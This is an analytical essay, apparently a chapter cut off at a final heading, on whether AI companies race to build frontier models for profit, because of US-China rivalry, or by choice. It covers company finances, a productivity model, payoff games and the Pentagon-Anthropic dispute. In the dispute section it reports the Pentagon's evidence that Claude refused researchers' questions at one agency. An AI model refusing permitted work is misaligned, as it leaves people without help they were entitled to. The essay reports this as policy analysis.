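A company with no rivals might still build frontier models if it expected them to make a lot of money. On this view, expected returns explain most of the spending, and competition mainly affects how fast companies build and how they divide the profits. Racing would then be each company's best choice whatever its rivals did, and the companies would face no dilemma.

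### What executives expect

Sundar Pichai made this case in February 2026, two weeks after Alphabet announced plans to spend up to 185 billion dollars that year. "The investment makes sense", he told reporters at a summit in India (Nolan, 2026, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says AI spending still makes sense*). He pointed to rising demand for Google Cloud, Alphabet's business renting out computing power, as a sign that returns had already begun. This goes further than his 2024 remark that underinvesting was the greater risk, because a company could agree with that remark and still expect to lose money whether or not it invested heavily.

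Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors the same month that AI spending was "already delivering results across the business" (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet plans to double capex spending to a possible $185 billion*). She said the money went to frontier models, better search and advertising, and capacity for cloud customers. These uses could have very different returns. If AI makes advertisements more effective, that is a good reason to buy chips, but it doesn't show that Alphabet needs one of the best models in the world.

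Executives also say they can't build fast enough to serve their customers. Pichai expected Alphabet to be short of capacity throughout 2026, and Amy Hood still said the same of Microsoft in the autumn. Amazon has large orders for chips that it won't start delivering in quantity until 2027.

A shortage shows that customers want the product at its current price, but not that the price covers the cost, because demand can also exceed supply when a company sells at a loss. The hyperscalers are profitable overall (Alphabet's profit rose 15% to 132.2 billion dollars in 2025). But a company spreads the cost of a data centre over the years it expects to use it, so most of the cost of the 2026 building programme will reduce profits later.

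### Orders that depend on other AI companies

Signed orders are stronger evidence than executives' optimism, because the customer has promised to pay. Gerut reports that Google Cloud had $240 billion of unfilled orders at the end of 2025, about $85 billion (55%) more than three months earlier. According to Wachter and Wachter, the leases Microsoft had signed but not yet begun grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. Because leases are costs, they show that Microsoft was confident but don't show whether its confidence was justified.

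Many of the orders come from companies whose ability to pay is uncertain. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic agreed in April 2026 to spend at least 110 billion dollars with Amazon over the following ten years. Amazon can treat this as evidence of demand, but Anthropic can pay only if it earns the money from customers or raises it from investors. The orders therefore rest partly on a forecast of how much people will pay for Claude and ChatGPT. Adding Anthropic's revenue to what it pays Amazon would also count some of the same money twice.

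### Revenue and losses at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's prospectus makes its accounts the best evidence available. American rules require an auditor to check the annual figures, but not the part-year ones. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.24 billion. The number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months grew from about 950 in September 2025 to more than 11,900 in September 2026. The five largest customers still provided about a quarter of revenue.

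Anthropic had an operating loss of 8.06 billion dollars in 2025, counting research and staff as well as the cost of serving customers. It then made an operating profit of 974 million dollars in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of 567 million in the third, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The third-quarter loss was about 3% of revenue, so Anthropic was close to covering its costs while growing 47% in three months.

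Anthropic's net loss of 80.7 billion dollars for the first half of the year came largely from an accounting rule. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) explains that the company had borrowed money through notes that lenders could exchange for shares. When the company became more valuable, so did the shares it might have to hand over, and it had to record the increase as a loss even though no cash left the company. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the half-year at positive 3.9 billion dollars.

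OpenAI's figures are less reliable because it hasn't published a prospectus. The table compares the two companies, in billions of dollars.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Source of the OpenAI figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 16.96 | about 10 | Investor documents seen by the Wall Street Journal |
| Operating loss, third quarter | 0.57 | 13.5 | The same documents, plus an unnamed source on pay in shares |
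| Funds at the end of September | 131.8 | more than 130 | OpenAI's own statement |
| Purchase and lease commitments | 895.4 | about 750, for computing | Wall Street Journal, with no source named |

OpenAI told investors that it had lost $10.9 billion in the quarter, Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. That "adjusted" figure excludes $2.6 billion in share-based pay, according to *WSJ*, Kommersant's summary of the Journal's report. Anthropic's operating loss includes such pay, so it is fairer to compare it with an OpenAI loss of $13.5 billion, or about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue.

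AI companies often quote annualised revenue, which estimates what a company would earn in a year at its latest pace. OpenAI calculates it by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. Sarah Friar confirmed on the record that the figure was close to 50 billion dollars at the end of September, but the report that it was no higher two months later relies on unnamed sources. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a figure of about 50 billion in October, 20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Quarterly revenue is a safer measure. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is about 68 billion for Anthropic and 40 billion for OpenAI.

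Ryan's *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that he had "never felt more confident" and credited the third-quarter growth to a doubling of sales to businesses. OpenAI expects revenue of about 35 billion dollars in 2026 and has told investors it could reach 105 billion in 2027, according to figures from The Information, a technology news site, that NTV reported. To reach 105 billion, OpenAI's revenue would have to average more than twice November's pace throughout 2027. According to the same figures, OpenAI expects to use up 45 billion dollars of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it forecast in February, and another 40 billion in 2027.

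### Can they pay for what they have ordered?

Anthropic must pay 69.8 billion dollars of its commitments within twelve months, and it had nearly twice that in cash and short-term investments even before it sold shares to the public. If the remaining 826 billion fell due evenly over the following nine years, Anthropic would owe about 92 billion a year. Its revenue would exceed that after one more quarter like the third, though it would also have other bills. More of the money is probably due in the earlier years, since the large agreement with SpaceXAI runs only into 2029.

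OpenAI's position looks harder. Its 750 billion dollars of commitments run to the end of the decade. Spread over four years, that is nearly 190 billion dollars a year, or almost four times its annualised revenue.

Both companies have fixed costs and uncertain sales. Anthropic warns in the filing that slow growth could leave it short of cash and even in default, because its customers mostly pay by use while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). Its customers can also leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If a company has sales of 100 and fixed costs of 95, a 10% fall in sales turns a profit of 5 into a loss of 5.

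Outside investors have judged Anthropic and OpenAI differently. They paid 83 dollars a share for Anthropic in November, and although the price briefly fell below that, it was 45% higher by early December. OpenAI had raised only 11 billion of the 20 billion dollars it was seeking in its latest round, by The Information's count. This is some evidence that investors are thinking about returns and not just buying anything connected with AI. However, some of Anthropic's backers have other reasons to invest. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC bought 26 billion dollars of its shares in a private sale, and several supply it with chips or computing power.

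### How productive AI would have to be

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jonathan Wachter, of the investment firm Point72, start from the five hyperscalers' spending and work out how productive the companies must believe AI has become.

The model is based on the assumption that the last dollar each company invests just breaks even. AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, and investors want a return of 15%, so the last 100 dollars of equipment must earn 40 dollars a year after running costs. Each extra purchase earns less than the one before, and companies stop buying when the next 100 dollars of equipment would earn less than 40 dollars a year. If AI becomes more productive, all of the equipment earns more and companies start buying again. The amount of equipment they want grows in proportion to productivity, doubling when productivity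 doubles.

The rest is arithmetic. In 2022 the companies spent 155 billion dollars, which Wachter and Wachter treat as just enough to replace the quarter of their equipment that wore out. They must then have owned about 620 billion dollars' worth. Suppose that they now want *m* times as much. Between 2024 and 2027 they must replace 155 billion of the old equipment in the first year, buy 620(*m* − 1) billion of additional equipment, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years, which costs 465*m* billion. Their actual and expected spending over the four years adds up to 2,452 billion, so

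155 + 620(*m* − 1) + 465*m* = 2,452

and *m* is about 2.7. If productivity had grown by less than that, some of the investment would lose money.

The result depends on a 2027 estimate that no company has confirmed. If spending stayed at 755 billion in 2027 instead of rising to 1,090 billion, *m* would be about 2.4. The required return affects the result only if it changes. If the companies had wanted 15% in 2022 but would now accept 10%, perhaps because they feared falling behind, the same formulas would give a factor of only 2.2.

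Wachter and Wachter calculate that a single jump of 2.7 would add a total of about 5 percentage points to American economic growth by 2030. The spending data support only this first jump, but they also consider two more of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030. They give each a 50% chance because that represents the greatest possible uncertainty about whether it will happen. If both happened, AI would make up 39% of the economy, and the extra growth would be 58 points according to the abstract, or about 40 according to the introduction.

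Even 5 points is far more than the economist Daron Acemoglu forecast in 2024. He looked at which tasks AI could perform and how much it would save on each, and concluded that it would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. It leaves out growth that comes from building more data centres, so the two forecasts don't measure exactly the same thing. Acemoglu's forecast also predates the models that produced nearly all of Anthropic's revenue. But these differences don't easily explain so wide a gap, so either AI will affect much more work than he expected or the companies are building too much.

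The model measures what managers believe, so it can't settle whether they are right. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers could be caught up in a bubble, as telecommunications managers were in the late 1990s when their companies laid far too much fibre-optic cable. Revenue so far doesn't rule that out. If every 100 dollars invested has to earn 40 dollars a year after running costs, the 755 billion dollars forecast for 2026 would have to earn about 300 billion a year. In the third quarter, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about 108 billion dollars a year, and both were making operating losses. Advertising, other cloud customers and future growth would have to supply the rest. They might, since much of the new equipment isn't running yet.

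### Why a probable failure can be worth funding

Someone can think that an AI project will probably lose money and still want to fund it. Suppose a data centre costs 100. There is a 90% chance that AI disappoints and the owner recovers only 20 by renting it out for other work, and a 10% chance that AI succeeds and the data centre earns 1,500. On average, the owner would receive 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1,500 = 168, a profit of 68, even though the most likely outcome is a loss of 80.

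The project breaks even if the chance of success is about 5.4%. An optimist who puts it at 10% should build, and a sceptic who puts it at 5% shouldn't. Both think the project is very likely to fail, and if it does, neither will have learned much about who was right. A prediction that most AI spending will be wasted therefore doesn't show that the companies are making a mistake.

The size of the success matters as much as its probability, and some founders believe it could be enormous. Amodei has described AI that would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", working 10 to 100 times faster than people. Wachter and Wachter interpret his numbers as 300 million additional workers who each produce as much as an average office worker, or 175,000 dollars a year, for a total of about 52 trillion dollars a year. In their model, reaching that total would take roughly three more jumps in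 productivity, one more than their most extreme scenario allows. If a company had a 1% chance of achieving this and capturing 1% of the value, its expected revenue would be about 5 billion dollars a year. But no one can check whether the chance is 1% or a hundredth of that, so the same argument could easily justify almost any amount of spending.

Risky bets are safer for investors who can make many of them. An investor with ten independent projects like the one above has a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. But AI projects aren't independent, because most of them will fail together if AI falls short of expectations. Meta could survive that, but OpenAI might not. OpenAI's shareholders can't lose more than they put in, and its lenders and suppliers would bear part of the loss. The gamble is therefore more attractive to shareholders than to everyone involved as a group, unless the lenders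 charge enough for the risk.

The gamble is also much better if a company can stop halfway. Suppose the owner can spend 30, find out whether AI will succeed, and spend the other 70 only if it will. If a half-finished data centre is worth nothing, the owner loses 30 in the bad case instead of 80, and expects to make 113 instead of 68. The project is then worth starting even if the chance of success is only about 2%. A company spending only because it expected AI to pay would want to build in stages wherever it could. Contracts that commit it to hundreds of billions of dollars in advance remove much of its freedom to stop.

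### When every company expects to win

Five companies can each expect a profit even though the industry is certain to make a loss. In another invented example, each spends 100 on a contest with a single prize of 300, and each believes it has a 40% chance of winning. Each therefore expects to win 120 on average and make a profit of 20. They can't all be right, because their chances would add up to 200%. Together they spend 500 to win 300, so the industry loses 200.

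This happens only because the companies are overconfident. If each knew that its chance was 20%, it would expect to win 60 after spending 100 and would stay out, unless it had some other reason to enter. If companies judge their chances correctly and each expects a profit, the industry's expected profit must also be positive, because it is the sum of theirs. The objection therefore applies most strongly to founders who are unusually sure of themselves, and people who weren't sure of themselves would probably not have started a frontier company.

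A second difficulty doesn't depend on anyone being wrong. Suppose Google spends 100 on AI to protect 150 of search profit that it would otherwise lose to chatbots. The spending pays, because it leaves Google 50 better off than doing nothing. But if nobody had built chatbots, Google would have kept the 150 and spent nothing. An executive could honestly call this a profitable investment, although it gives Google no reason to race if everyone else stopped. Expected profit supports this view only if it comes from new business rather than from defending old business against rivals.

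Wachter and Wachter consider whether companies are building too much because each hopes to take most of the market. They repeat their calculation assuming that each company expects to be the only one left in 2027, and find that productivity would need to have grown by a factor of 2.0 for Amazon, 3.1 for Alphabet and 6.1 for Oracle. They infer that the companies expect a large jump even on that assumption. But the calculation leaves out competition for customers. Oracle could want six times as much equipment because it hopes to win business from Amazon, without thinking that AI has become six times as productive. The calculation could also err in the other direction, since companies with little competition may build less to keep prices high, and then the true jump would be larger than their spending suggests.

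Even a very productive technology may earn its makers little if customers get most of the benefit. OpenAI has cut the prices of its newest models to win customers from Anthropic, according to Jin. If rivals keep responding with their own cuts, AI could be worth trillions to the economy while the companies that built it earn a poor return.

### Aims other than profit

Some founders have goals other than profit. Anthropic's prospectus describes the company's purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that when the company listed its shares, Amodei spoke about losing his father to a disease that later became curable, and about how AI could speed up medical research. Someone who believes this has a reason to hurry even without competitors, because people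 die while they wait for a cure. They might accept lower profits or a higher risk of losing money to develop the technology sooner.

The wish to shape the technology isn't a financial motive, but it depends on rivals just as much as the fear of losing customers does. Amodei said on the same day that "we have a rare opportunity to shape it for the better" (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). A company with no rivals could shape AI while building it as slowly and carefully as it liked. A company has to stay at the frontier to have influence only if others would otherwise get there first and do it worse. Believing that AI will transform the world also doesn't always make people want to go faster. Amodei has asked the whole industry to slow down because he thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

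These statements are hard to weigh because a noble purpose helps to attract staff and customers. Anthropic's founders do have enough control to put their aims ahead of profit. But they still have to pay their suppliers, and a company that needs outside money can't ignore its revenue for long. In early December, Bloomberg reported a memo in which Brockman told OpenAI's staff that the company was going to be publicly traded and that outsiders would look more closely at its business results. According to NTV, management asked staff to put projects that would soon bring in money ahead of adding users, and Brockman wanted most projects to aim for results within about six months.

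## The view that national rivalry obliges the companies to race

Many American politicians give the AI companies a reason to hurry that has little to do with profit. They say that the United States is in a race with China, that the companies are running it on the country's behalf, and that slowing down would be dangerous even if every company wanted to. The argument has three premises:

- The country with the most advanced AI will be far more powerful than its rivals.
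- China will keep going if American companies slow down.
- The United States competes in AI mainly through private companies.

If all three are true, the companies must not slow down, or at least not by so much that China overtakes them.

### Aschenbrenner's version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most detailed case for this view in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his book-length essay series *Situational Awareness*. His main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

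Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to squeeze a century of military progress into less than ten years. At that rate, each year brings at least ten years' worth of new weapons, so a lead of two or three years would be as large as the coalition's lead over Iraq. He thinks such a lead would be decisive even against a nuclear power. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile. If AI improved fast enough, a lead of a few months might be decisive.

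The conclusion depends heavily on how much AI speeds up military progress. If AI only doubled the speed, a three-year lead would be worth six years, which is useful but far less than the advantage the American-led coalition had in the Gulf War. Armies also have to build weapons and learn to use them, and Aschenbrenner concedes that there may be many such frictions. Better technology does not always win wars either, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Still, a defence ministry that gave him only a 10% chance of being right would have good reason to worry.

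He was less sure about China. In 2024 he rated its models as no better than those of second-tier American laboratories, and he wrote that he didn't know the Communist Party's intentions. He still expected China to make an enormous effort once its leaders saw what was at stake. He also thought a treaty would fail. The arms agreements of the 1980s left each side with thousands of warheads, so a side that secretly built more would have gained little. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a side that cheated could win everything. This matches the case in the two-company game where a company gains so much by racing alone that it would race even if it trusted the other to hold back.

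But Aschenbrenner leaves room for America to slow down. He wants a lead of about two years so that it can "cash in" part of it, perhaps by delaying for six months at a critical moment to make the systems safe. He also thinks the American laboratories' security is so poor that China could steal their work. If he's right, American companies that go faster also speed China up, and better security might do more for the American lead than another data centre. In the next essay of the series, he predicts that the government will take charge of the work, which is now in private hands.

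He also had money at stake. Lawfare pointed out that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same ideas.

### What American officials have said

The Trump administration made winning the race official policy in July 2025. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) declares that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and compares it to the space race. Trump's opening statement calls unchallenged technological dominance "a national security imperative".

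Officials repeated the argument in September 2026, as calls for a slowdown grew. On 8 September the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" (Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). Bloomberg's reporters thought the remark was aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes. Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins" and told reporters that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it there (The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

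Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China", Reuters reported in *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Two days earlier, he had told CNN that "China will overlap us", according to Murphy's *Mike Johnson Punts AI Regulation Question* (2026).

At least some of these officials mean a different race from Aschenbrenner's. The White House wrote in the plan that the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" would set global standards and reap the benefits. That is a competition for customers, more like the one between Apple's phones and Google's than the race to build the first atomic bomb. It has no fixed end, and the country in second place still benefits. A six-month delay in the next frontier model would matter much less in that competition than price or reliability. The comparison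 with the space race can also support the case against racing, since the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and the first astronaut but gained no lasting advantage from either.

Bessent has taken a milder line elsewhere. He told a House committee on 15 September that the administration wanted "the optimal growth rate" for AI, taking safety into account (Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*). In October the United States was preparing to propose an emergency AI notification system to China, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). Rivals can set up such a system without much trust, as Washington and Moscow did with their hotline in 1963, but it makes sense only if both sides fear something besides losing the race.

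### From the country to the company

Even if the United States must stay ahead of China, it doesn't follow that Anthropic or Google must keep racing. If one of the five American frontier companies slowed down, the country would still have four others. The argument from national rivalry therefore gives a single company little reason to keep racing, but it is a serious objection to all of them slowing together. Commercial rivalry has the opposite effect, because it harms a company that slows alone much more than it harms companies that all slow together.

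Johnson's position seems inconsistent. He rejects a moratorium because of China, yet he said of the companies on the same day that "if they want to slow it down, they should". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, likewise told them to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. But if all five companies took this advice, China would gain as much as it would from a legally required moratorium. The position makes sense if Johnson and Sacks expect most of the companies to ignore the advice, or if they object mainly to government control.

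The two-company game can show how large the threat from China must be to change the companies' choices. In one version, each company gets 3 if both slow and 1 if both race, while a company that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. If China catches up only when both slow, and this lowers each company's payoff by *c*, then each gets 3 − *c* when both slow.

| Cost to each company if China catches up | What the companies do |
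|---|---|
| *c* below 1 | Each slows if it trusts the other to slow |
| *c* between 1 and 2 | Each races whatever the other does, though both would be better off slowing |
| *c* above 2 | Each races whatever the other does, and both are better off than if both slowed |

If *c* is 1.5, for example, each company earns 1.5 when both slow down, but a company that races alone earns 2, so both race and earn 1 each. A fairly modest threat can therefore turn a game in which trust could get both companies to slow down into one in which each gains by racing even if it trusts the other to slow down.

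But *c* is the cost to the company, and most of the harm from Chinese dominance would fall on other people. A patriotic founder might count all of that harm, but a company that cares mainly about profit would count only its own lost sales, unless the government made it care about the rest.

Amodei accepts much of the argument about China and still wants to slow down. He thinks the rivalry limits how much American companies can slow, but doesn't oblige them to go as fast as they can. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports his view that they can slow only within their lead, because Chinese projects would pass them if they slowed further. If the lead were six months and American companies halved their pace while China kept its own, the lead would be gone in a year. He therefore wants to limit China's access to chips and stop the theft of models, which he thinks could widen the lead over the next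 three to five years.

### How a government changes the companies' incentives

A government can make racing more profitable, most obviously through contracts, but so far these have been small. Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth $200 million in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Even if all the money had arrived in one year, it would have been about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue and well under 1% of what the company earned in the first nine months of 2026.

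Land and electricity probably matter more, because companies sometimes can't buy them at any price. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order, listed on the administration's *AI Action Plan* website, to speed up federal permits for data centres and open federal land to them. The next day the Energy Department named four of its own sites for data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

Diplomats can help with sales too. Trump signed a second order that day to promote exports of American AI, and under the plan the Commerce and State Departments are to work with industry to deliver it abroad (Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*). Two months earlier, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments had announced a data-centre campus there with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia soon joined its first part.

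The government can also remove rules that slow AI development. The action plan isn't binding, but it directs agencies to do this, as MWE's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* explains. State laws are harder for Washington to remove. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate rejected the measure by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

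But the administration has kept at least one restraint on the companies, their legal liability. Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that AI companies shouldn't get "a blank check on liability", because the best safeguard was to hold them responsible for what they build (FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A company that could lose billions of dollars in court after a cyberattack by its model has a reason to test the model for longer, whatever China does.

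A third method is to hold back foreign competitors. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of extracting billions of tokens, the units of text that models process, from American models to train their own. Such measures protect American companies' sales, which increases the reward for winning the race. They may also lengthen the American lead, which gives the companies more room to slow down. Amodei supports them for this reason, while Bessent talks about keeping the technology from "the bad guys".

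### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Finally, a government can pressure a company that holds back. The best-documented case is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026, although the company was holding back from certain military uses, not from building better models.

Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national-security customers but still barred them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or large-scale spying on Americans. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that language, and the company refused. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)).

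Hegseth made designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both. In August a judge in California found one designation unlawful and ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. It found "no causal connection" between the order and Anthropic's public statements, and concluded that the government had acted because contract talks failed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the two courts made conflicting findings about the government's motive.

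According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon presented evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and it feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. If a country competes through private companies, its government will want to control how their models can be used, and the companies may not agree.

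Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has overturned several similar rulings since 2018.

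Anthropic estimates that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). The company still multiplied its revenue and raised 81 billion dollars from investors that November. So a large AI company can defy the Pentagon and prosper, at least while its other customers stay.

The American government is not known to have punished a company for developing AI more slowly. The nearest example is a post Trump wrote after Amodei's call to slow down, which accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel" and mentioned the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies (Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'*). Trump was arguing that this power made new safety rules unnecessary, so the post isn't clearly a threat against slowing down. An executive who had watched the Pentagon dispute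 might still take it as one.

### Other countries with a national developer

Other governments also support AI companies, and their main rival isn't always China. France has backed Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, with money from its public investment bank. Late that year it joined Germany and Italy in pressing for lighter European rules on general-purpose models, and President Emmanuel Macron warned that Europe might end up regulating things it no longer invented. He feared falling behind the United States as well as China. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have their own developers, including the Saudi state company Humain, but Emirati state-backed money has also gone into OpenAI and xAI. Gulf support therefore helps fund the American race at least as much as it starts a new one. Aschenbrenner, the best-known advocate of beating China, had warned against building data centres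 in "dictatorships that offer easy money", but American policy in Abu Dhabi went against his advice.

### How companies use the argument

AI companies often bring up China when they want something from Washington. In February 2025 the White House asked for advice on its AI action plan. OpenAI replied in March, warning that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. It asked for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train models on copyrighted work. If Chinese developers could use such material freely and American ones couldn't, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". The copyright request would have been worth a great deal to OpenAI even if China had no AI industry, because authors and newspapers were suing the company.

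In its submission the same month, Anthropic also cited China, but it asked for tighter controls on chip exports, government testing of models for security risks, and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. Nvidia, which sells the chips, also wants America to stay ahead but opposes the export controls, and each company recommends the policy that suits its business. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and argued that they encouraged China to develop its own chips.

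Appeals to rivalry with China predate the current AI race. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his testimony to Congress in April 2018, which a photographer captured, included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House's collection of endorsements, includes praise for America's leadership in AI from a group outside the technology industry, the soft-drinks lobby American Beverage.

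None of this shows that the companies are insincere. A better test of sincerity is whether they ever give up money to act on their argument. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies, wherever they were based, and said this would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, a substantial sum for a company whose revenue that year was $4.59 billion. The ban also helped Anthropic by making it harder for Chinese competitors to copy Claude, but it is still stronger evidence of real concern than any submission asking for a favour.

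### Would the companies race without China?

If rivalry with China caused the race, the companies should have started spending heavily once they had a serious Chinese competitor. The usual date for that is 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. The table lists the hyperscalers' capital expenditure, in billions of dollars, alongside events in the two countries.

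| Year | Capex | American companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT in November | No model close to the frontier |
| 2023 | 150 | Microsoft invests billions more in OpenAI, Google merges its two AI laboratories, and Musk founds xAI | Alibaba releases its first Qwen models |
| 2024 | 226 | Amazon raises its commitment to Anthropic to $8 billion | DeepSeek releases V3 in December |
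| 2025 | 381 | OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate in January | DeepSeek releases R1 in January |
| 2026 | about 776–796 | Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in quarterly revenue | Moonshot and Zhipu release models close to the American frontier |

Spending rose by half in 2024, before R1 was released. Companies had also decided on some of the 2025 increase by then. Microsoft announced on 3 January that it would spend about 80 billion dollars on AI data centres that fiscal year. On 24 January, Meta published a plan to spend 60 to 65 billion dollars. R1 had come out only four days earlier, too recently to have prompted a plan of that size.

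Private emails from Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Kevin Scott also cite American rivals, chiefly Google. Aschenbrenner himself wrote in 2024 that American companies had bet far more on AI than Chinese ones had. His example of a competitor that reacted late was Google after the release of ChatGPT.

R1's release may be the wrong date to use, since people can fear a competitor before it arrives. The American government clearly feared Chinese competition by October 2022, when it restricted chip sales to China, a month before ChatGPT's release. But that earlier date fits the idea that China started the race even less well, because the hyperscalers' total spending stayed flat through 2023 and took off only after ChatGPT had shown that there were customers to win. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Musk would very probably have raced each other even if China had never trained a model.

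Competition with China could still be keeping the race going. Most of the growth in spending came after DeepSeek released R1. Early in 2025, Alphabet planned to spend about 75 billion dollars that year and Amazon about 100 billion, but Alphabet spent 91 billion and Amazon 132 billion. Customers were also buying far more AI by then (Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025), so the timing can't show how much of the increase, if any, was a response to China.

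There is better evidence that rivalry with China makes the race harder to stop. After Amodei's essay, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed the call for a slowdown, and Musk and Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed. If they meant it, several of the main competitors might have accepted a common rule limiting the speed of every frontier company. The American government was best placed to impose one, but its leaders refused, citing China.

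The refusal may also make China less willing to slow down, as in a security dilemma. Chinese commentators saw Amodei's request for tighter chip controls as proof that the slowdown was aimed at China. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told the state-run Global Times that "no company will actually slow down". He thought American companies wanted everyone else to slow down while they kept going, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). A Chinese official who believed that would advise his own companies to hurry, and American officials could then cite those companies as a reason not to slow down.

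It's harder to know whether Washington would have agreed to a limit if China weren't competing. Trump also called the industry's fears a "hoax", and Sacks accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hobble newer rivals. Neither objection concerns China. Johnson does object because of China, and as Speaker he largely controls what the House votes on. He has rejected an international agency to regulate AI, but he also said that Trump and Xi Jinping needed to monitor AI and "make commitments to one another". If China really is his main objection, such commitments could partly answer it.

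## The view that racing is a choice

Critics of the race deny that anything forces the companies to take part. Some think the payoffs differ from those of an arms race, because a company that wins with unsafe AI may suffer the same disaster as everyone else. Others think talk of a race helps cause it, and that much of this talk comes from people who profit from it.

### If the winner also loses

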